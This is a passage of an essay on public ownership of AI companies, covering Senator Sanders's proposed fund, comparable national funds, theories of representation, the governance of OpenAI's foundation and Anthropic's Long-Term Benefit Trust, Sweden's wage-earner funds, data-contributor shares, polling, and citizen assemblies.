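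Americans argued about public ownership of shares in the 1930s, when Congress created Social Security, the national pension system. According to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican who supported the programme, worried that investing its reserves in companies would give Washington too much power over business. Some supporters of the New Deal shared his concern. Congress allowed the programme to hold only special government bonds, and within four years it had mostly abandoned the plan to build a large reserve.

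The Hoover Institution's best example of an insulated fund is Canada's public pension investment board. Parliament created the board in 1997, and it manages more than C$700 billion. An independent process selects its directors for their expertise, and they appoint the managers and set the investment policy.

| Fund | Who runs it | How the public can change its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's pension board | Directors chosen for expertise | The federal government and most provinces must agree |
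| Norway's fund | The central bank | Parliament can vote, or the finance ministry can issue new rules |
| Alaska's fund | Trustees whom the governor appoints | Legislators set payments each year; spending the principal needs a public vote |
| S. 4825's fund | Commissioners whom the president could probably fire | Congress can pass a law, but the president can veto it |

The barriers that protect a fund from politicians also protect it from voters. Suppose an AI fund had a board like Canada's, and the board kept voting to release models that most Americans thought were dangerous. People could elect a new president and a new Congress and still have to wait years for a new board. This matters more for a fund with half the votes in companies that affect people's jobs and safety than for a pension fund, whose members mostly want good returns.

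Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public stakes overlook what democracy could gain from them. A handful of AI companies are already changing workplaces and public debate, and the question for Wilkins and Tucker is whether the public gets any meaningful say. They criticise the Trump administration for acquiring its stakes with little public discussion, but note that European governments have used shares in companies such as Volkswagen and Renault to limit the movement of jobs abroad.

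The argument for a public fund is strongest when we compare the fund with the present owners. No voter can remove the seven founders who hold most of the general vote at Anthropic, whereas people in Lower Saxony can vote out the premier who sits on Volkswagen's board. But Lower Saxony had seats on that board throughout the years of emissions cheating. Public seats give voters someone to hold responsible, but they don't ensure that this person finds out what the company is doing.

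The *Slaughter* ruling could make an AI fund more democratic in one sense, because its commissioners would answer to an elected president. But presidential elections would give voters little control over how the fund votes its shares. People choose a president every four years on dozens of issues, and few would change their vote over the fund's decisions at Nvidia's annual meeting. Between elections, the president could use the fund's votes to help a friend or punish a critic.

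Norway's division of work is a better model. Congress could settle political questions in published rules, for example by telling the fund's representatives to oppose the release of any model that had failed a named safety test. Independent managers would handle financial decisions, such as when to sell shares. The division would be less clear than in Norway, whose fund usually owns only a percent or two of each company. A fund with half the votes would face decisions that the rules didn't cover, and whoever could fire its managers would have a lot of influence over them.

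## Who has the right to represent the public as owner

Even an honest and competent fund manager needs some right to act for the people whose shares she holds. Several bodies already act for the public in AI companies or would do so, including the commission in Senator Sanders's bill, the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and companies that offer shares "for the public". Voters would not directly elect the members of any of them.

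### What makes someone a representative

Most modern work on this subject starts from Hanna Pitkin's book *The Concept of Representation* (1967). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains, Pitkin divides formal representation into two parts. Authorisation is how a representative gets the position, such as by election or appointment. Accountability is the power of the people represented to punish the representative or make her respond to them. Neither depends on how well she does the job, so a lazy senator still formally represents her state, and a stranger who writes to Congress about the state's problems does not, however wise he is.

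Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, objects that this approach treats the people represented as already known. He thinks representatives also make claims about who those people are and what they want, and audiences can accept or reject these claims. For example, Sam Altman argues that a financial stake is the best way for the public to share in AI's gains, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). His argument portrays the public as wanting income from AI. Some people may care more about slowing it down, and the offer gives them no way to say so. Saward calls this silencing, though he adds that people can always answer back by asking "who are you to tell me what I want?"

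Saward's theory helps explain how unelected groups come to speak for people, but it is less useful for deciding which of them should have power. Thomas Fossen notes in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* that representatives who create their own constituency escape both the authorisation and the accountability that elections are supposed to provide. That may not matter much when people can ignore the representative, as they can a campaigner, but they can't ignore a body that decides which AI models a company releases.

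Four tests follow from these ideas. The first two come from Pitkin, and the third from Saward's point about how representatives portray a constituency:

- Who authorised the representative?
- Who can remove it?
- Whom does it cover?
- What may it decide?

The fourth test comes from an old dispute about whether a representative should be a delegate, who follows instructions, or a trustee, who uses her own judgment. A fund that must oppose any model that fails a named safety test is mostly a delegate, while one that must "promote public safety" is a trustee and needs stronger authorisation because it decides more. A body is an illegitimate representative if it acts in people's name without their authorisation and they cannot hold it to account, even if its decisions are good.

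### Applying the tests

| Body | Who authorised it | Who can remove its members | Whom it claims to act for | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission in Sanders's bill | Congress, the president and the Senate | Probably the president | Americans | How to vote half of the shares in large AI companies |
| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI's founders, then its own directors | Its own directors, or a court | All of humanity | Who sits on OpenAI's board, and how to spend the foundation's money |
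| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic's board, then the trustees | The trustees, when a term ends | All of humanity | Who fills four of Anthropic's seven board seats |
| Company offering shares | Its own directors | Whoever elects those directors | The public | How many shares to offer, and on what terms |

**The commission** would have the strongest authorisation, because elected politicians would create it and choose its members. Sanders told reporters that its decisions "will be accountable to the public", Roll Call reports. That accountability would be indirect, since voters could punish a bad commissioner only by voting against the president or members of Congress. The commission would also have wide discretion, because its five goals are broad.

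The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose new directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the power to dismiss the company's directors lay mostly with those directors themselves. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can ask a court to step in if the foundation misuses its assets. Voters elect both officials, so people in those two states have an indirect way to hold the foundation accountable, but people in other states and countries have none.

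Employees and investors have had much more influence over OpenAI than the public has. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted him out then left the board. The staff may have been right, but this showed that they could remove directors who were supposed to act for humanity, and the public had no comparable way to do so.

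**The Long-Term Benefit Trust** is more independent on paper. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the trustees have no financial interest in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic later said that they choose successors in consultation with the company.

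The trustees' power has limits that outsiders can't fully check. According to the 2023 description, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, but the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust is not public. loops also found that one of the trust's four board seats was empty on 7 October. The vacancy left the trust without a majority, since the board had three directors from the trust and three others. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie.

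The trust can stop some company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left.

The political theorist Jane Mansbridge offers a possible defence of such a body. She argues that choosing a representative who already shares your aims can work better than watching and punishing one who does not. The representative then mainly has to explain her decisions. Anthropic looked for trustees with good character and relevant expertise, and paid none of them in shares. But in Mansbridge's model the people represented choose their representative, whereas Anthropic chose the trustees itself. The trust also has no duty to publish explanations of its decisions.

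Explanations would be especially useful because nobody has defined what benefits humanity. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure that benefit (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

A company can give away shares without the public's permission. But if it wants something in return, such as lighter regulation or an end to authors' legal claims, it needs to deal with someone who has a legitimate right to make that concession on the public's behalf. A president can claim to have been elected to do that, but Congress controls public property and writes the laws. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration might avoid asking Congress by putting the shares into a government-affiliated body. This would be quicker, but it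 would skip the one step at which elected lawmakers could reject the terms.

Anthropic plans to set aside shares without involving the government. In October 2026 it committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to shareholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. At the listing price, 5% is worth $75 billion, far more than OpenAI's suggested gift.

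The fund might give money to charities or directly to groups such as displaced workers, and it is not allowed to spend its shares on lobbying or political donations. But it is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so Anthropic decides who benefits. If the board chose to help unemployed programmers in Ohio instead of call-centre workers in Manila, neither group could appeal or vote anyone out. The fund could do a lot of good, but it is corporate philanthropy and gives the public no ownership.

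### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Sweden has already fought over whether one part of the public may own companies on behalf of the rest. In the 1970s its unions negotiated similar pay for similar work at every company. This held down wages at the most profitable companies, so their shareholders kept more of the profit. The main union confederation, LO, asked the economist Rudolf Meidner for a solution. In 1975 he proposed that larger companies issue new shares worth 20% of their yearly profits to funds that unions would control.

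The funds would have taken over slowly. If a company's yearly profit is 10% of its value, the new shares equal 2% of the existing stock each year. After *t* years the funds own

1 − 1/1.02^*t*

of the company, which reaches half after 35 years. If the profit is 20% of the company's value, it takes about 18 years.

Opponents objected that unions represented their members, not all Swedes. Pensioners, students, shopkeepers and parents at home had no vote in a union, though a large company's decisions could affect them too. A union that owned a company would also have been on both sides of pay negotiations. Supporters could reply that roughly four in five Swedish employees belonged to a union, while far fewer people owned many shares. The unions were therefore more representative than the existing owners, but they still had no authority over people who had never joined.

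The Social Democrats, who were close to LO, lost power in 1976 and regained it in 1982. The law parliament passed in late 1983 was much weaker than Meidner's plan.

| | Meidner's plan | The 1983 law |
|---|---|---|
| How the funds got shares | Companies issued new ones | The funds bought them on the stock market |
| Who paid | Shareholders, through dilution | Companies, through a 20% tax on profits above an allowance and slightly higher pension contributions |
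| Who ran the funds | Unions | Five government-appointed boards, each with at least five of nine members representing wage earners |
| Limit on control | None, so the funds could win a majority | Each fund had to stay below 8% of a listed company's votes |

Unions kept some direct influence. If a company's local union asked, a fund had to give it half of the votes attached to the fund's shares in that company.

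The weaker law did not satisfy opponents. Between 80,000 and 100,000 people marched against the funds in Stockholm in October 1983. Even the Social Democratic finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, disliked them, and a photographer caught him in parliament writing a poem that mocked them. A centre-right government won the 1991 election and abolished the funds, which by then held about 20 billion kronor. It put about half the money into research and much of the rest into venture capital. The Social Democrats returned to power in 1994 but did not bring the funds back.

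The funds Sweden actually created do well on the first two tests, because an elected parliament authorised them and voters later got rid of them, but they were weak on coverage. They also paid nothing directly to households, so most Swedes lost no visible income when the funds closed. A yearly payment to everyone might have won them more defenders, as it has for Alaska's fund.

Sanders's commission would reserve only one of its seven seats for labour, so it would be less open to the Swedish objection. It would still leave out everyone who lives outside the United States.

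### Which public

Sanders argues in his article that because AI is built on humanity's knowledge, "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity." His bill would pay only Americans, who make up about 4% of humanity. If the fund split its $350 billion a year among all 8.3 billion people, each would get about $42 instead of $1,023.

If people are paid because their writing trained the models, much of the money should go abroad. Less than half of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of websites that many developers train on, are in English, and people in Britain, India and Nigeria wrote some of those. Developers often give English text extra weight, so Americans' contribution is probably well above 4%, though it is far below 100%.

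Congress has better reasons to pay Americans first. It can tax companies in the United States, it answers to American voters, and Americans live beside the data centres. But these reasons rest on citizenship and jurisdiction, so they would apply equally to an AI trained entirely on French novels. Nayebi likewise says that his estimates of how much governments could collect do not show who should receive the money.

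As a compromise, the fund could send a tenth of its yearly payout abroad, which would reduce each American's payment by about $102. That tenth, $35 billion, would provide about $43, or two weeks' income, to each of the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day. American voters might reject this, but Sanders would have little reason to oppose it, given his own argument.

Control is harder to share across borders than money. A Filipino worker whose job depends on what OpenAI releases cannot vote for the president who would appoint the commissioners. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust are meant to benefit all of humanity, including her, but she has no vote there either. So far, the bodies meant to serve the most people have the weakest authority to represent them. Governments could create an international shareholder by treaty, but each would want seats on it, including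 the many that are not democratic. For now, other countries would have more control over AI by regulating it at home.

### Shares for people who supplied the data

Another approach is to define the owners by what they contributed, wherever they live. Anthropic's leaders considered this in 2021, according to *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership*, an essay from RadicalxChange, a group that promotes new forms of ownership. An internal memo, which became public through a lawsuit over pirated books, proposed treating a trained model as a kind of company in which the people whose data trained it would hold equity in proportion to their contribution. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the margin that the industry might end up there anyway, but "not without a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony".

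No AI company has done this. RadicalxChange says that a company can't afford to pay for data while its rivals train on the same material for free, and that writers acting alone have almost no bargaining power. It wants Congress to let writers negotiate as groups without breaking antitrust law, as farmers have been able to do since 1922. If talks failed, an arbitrator would set the terms.

Measuring who contributed what is harder. A standard method, the Shapley value, averages what each source adds across every order in which the sources could be added. Suppose a model would earn $60 million if trained only on books, $40 million if trained only on news, and $80 million if trained on both. Books add $60 million if they come first and $40 million if they come second, so their share is $50 million. News adds $40 million if it comes first and $20 million if it comes second, so its share is $30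 million.

With two sources, this takes two or three training runs. With 30 sources, there are more than a billion combinations, and training a leading model even once is very expensive. Researchers can estimate the values more cheaply, but AI companies argue that even the estimates would cost more than the data is worth.

Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez, whose work the essay describes, suggest using information that developers already have, such as the data mixture, which is the share of training text that comes from each kind of source. If books made up 20% of the text, authors as a group might get 20% of the money for contributors.

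The other part is a scaling law, which describes how a model improves with more data and helps show how much money contributors should get in total. In a well-known law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, the part of a model's error that depends on the amount of data *D* is proportional to

1/*D*^0.28.

Halving the data therefore increases that part of the error by about 21%. Somebody would still have to work out the dollar cost of the extra errors, because it can't be calculated from the law.

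This is good enough to divide money among broad groups, but not among individuals. If authors were paid by the word, a website that published a million machine-written pages would earn more than a careful novelist. Developers also choose the training mixture, so they could use fewer books to reduce what they owe authors. Sometimes that would be a sensible response to the price, but auditors would need access to training records to check that developers report the mixture honestly.

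Data shares would do more than an equal dividend for the novelist whose books trained Claude. A contributors' association could easily pass the first two tests if people chose to join and elected its leaders. But it would have no right to represent a nurse who had never published anything, even if AI changed her job. Its members would also gain when the company's shares rose, so they might oppose costly safety rules. Data shares can compensate contributors, but the general public would still need its own representative.

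### What the polls show

Most Americans seem to like the idea of a public stake. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 US adults conducted from 18 to 29 June, with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. Verasight, a polling company, named no outside sponsor. It asked respondents whether they supported a proposed law that would make AI companies hand over half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Some randomly chosen respondents saw a version of the question that named Sanders.

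| Group | Support, Sanders not named | Support, Sanders named |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 69% | 64% |
| Republicans | 59% | 48% |

Without his name, 82% of Democrats and 77% of independents were in favour. Among all adults, support was well above half in both versions, and the five-point difference between them could be chance. If half of the sample saw each version, the margin of error is about 4 points for each figure and 5.6 points for the difference.

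The question mentions a benefit, public ownership, but no drawbacks. It omits that pension funds would lose half of their stakes and that the president would nominate the people who vote the shares. In *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, Stanciuc (2026) also raises the effects of wording and objections about property rights and investment. A fairer test would give respondents the main arguments on both sides first.

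Public support for the fund would not authorise its later decisions, even if a poll measured that support perfectly. Suppose 69% of people want the fund, but 60% of those supporters want the largest possible payments and 40% want it to slow down dangerous AI. Then only 41% of the public backs a fund that puts payments first, and only 28% backs one that puts safety first. A commissioner deciding whether to delay or release a profitable model could not claim that 69% of Americans had asked for either choice.

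The same survey suggests that more people support government oversight of AI than trust the government to carry it out. It found that 81% would let the government block the release of a risky AI system, but only 30% trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe. Another 14% trusted Anthropic more, and more than half chose neither.

### Assemblies, direct votes and elected trustees

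People could instead take part in the fund's decisions themselves. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose ordinary people by lottery so that they roughly resemble the population. The members hear from experts, discuss the question and vote on recommendations. Some political theorists treat a lottery as a form of authorisation, because everyone has a chance of being chosen.

An assembly's influence depends on what happens to its recommendations. In Ireland, 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and 66% of voters agreed the next year in a referendum that the constitution required for the change. In France, 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate change. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but nothing else bound him, and his government dropped or weakened many. The members gave its response an average of 3.3 out of 10.

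Assemblies are also less random than they look, because most people decline to take part. Britain's climate assembly invited 30,000 households in 2019, and about 6% replied. The organisers balanced the final group by age, education and views on climate change, but they could not include people unwilling to give up several weekends.

An assembly could reasonably decide how much income the public should give up for more safety testing, but it could not judge a confidential test result the night before a release. Congress could ask an assembly to draft the fund's voting rules, and could commit in advance to a public vote on the draft.

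Alternatively, each citizen could vote a share of the fund's stock. This would address Stanford's complaint in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches* that every current proposal leaves the equity with the government. But turnout would probably be low, since individual investors in American companies usually vote only about 30% of their shares, while institutions vote around 80%.

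Suppose a fund owns half of a company, and citizens vote 30% of its shares while private holders vote 80% of theirs. Citizens then cast 15% of all possible votes and private holders cast 40%, so the public has only 27% of the votes cast. If citizens split 60 to 40, the larger side leads the smaller by just 3% of the company's shares. Direct voting would therefore give private owners control, even though it is very democratic.

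The fund could vote all of its shares in the same proportions as the citizens who took part. That would restore the public's full voting weight, but a small and possibly well-organised minority would decide for everyone. People might find it easier to choose once among a few published policies, such as "highest payments" or "safety first", and the fund would vote their part of the shares accordingly. The asset managers BlackRock and Vanguard already offer some of their investors a similar choice.

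Citizens could also elect the fund's trustees. Turnout is often low in elections for specialised posts. When England and Wales first elected commissioners to oversee the police in 2012, about 15% of voters took part. Turnout rose to about 27% in 2016, when most areas held other local elections on the same day. Americans could elect trustees at the midterms, when nearly half of eligible voters usually turn out.

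Such elections can change what a public company does. In Nebraska, voters elect the boards of the state's largest electricity suppliers, all of which are publicly owned. Environmental campaigners helped elect directors who favoured cleaner power, and by the end of 2021 the three largest suppliers had all set goals of net-zero carbon emissions, even though Republicans run the state. However, one of the three later postponed plans to stop burning coal at a plant in Omaha.

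Elected trustees would pass the first two tests better than Sanders's commissioners, because voters could remove them without removing a president. But AI companies would have far more reason to spend money on these elections than anyone has in Nebraska. A company worth $1.5 trillion could spend $100 million to defeat one trustee, at a cost to shareholders of less than a cent per $100 of stock. Congress could fund every candidate's campaign, but under current Supreme Court rulings it could not stop the companies from buying their own advertisements.
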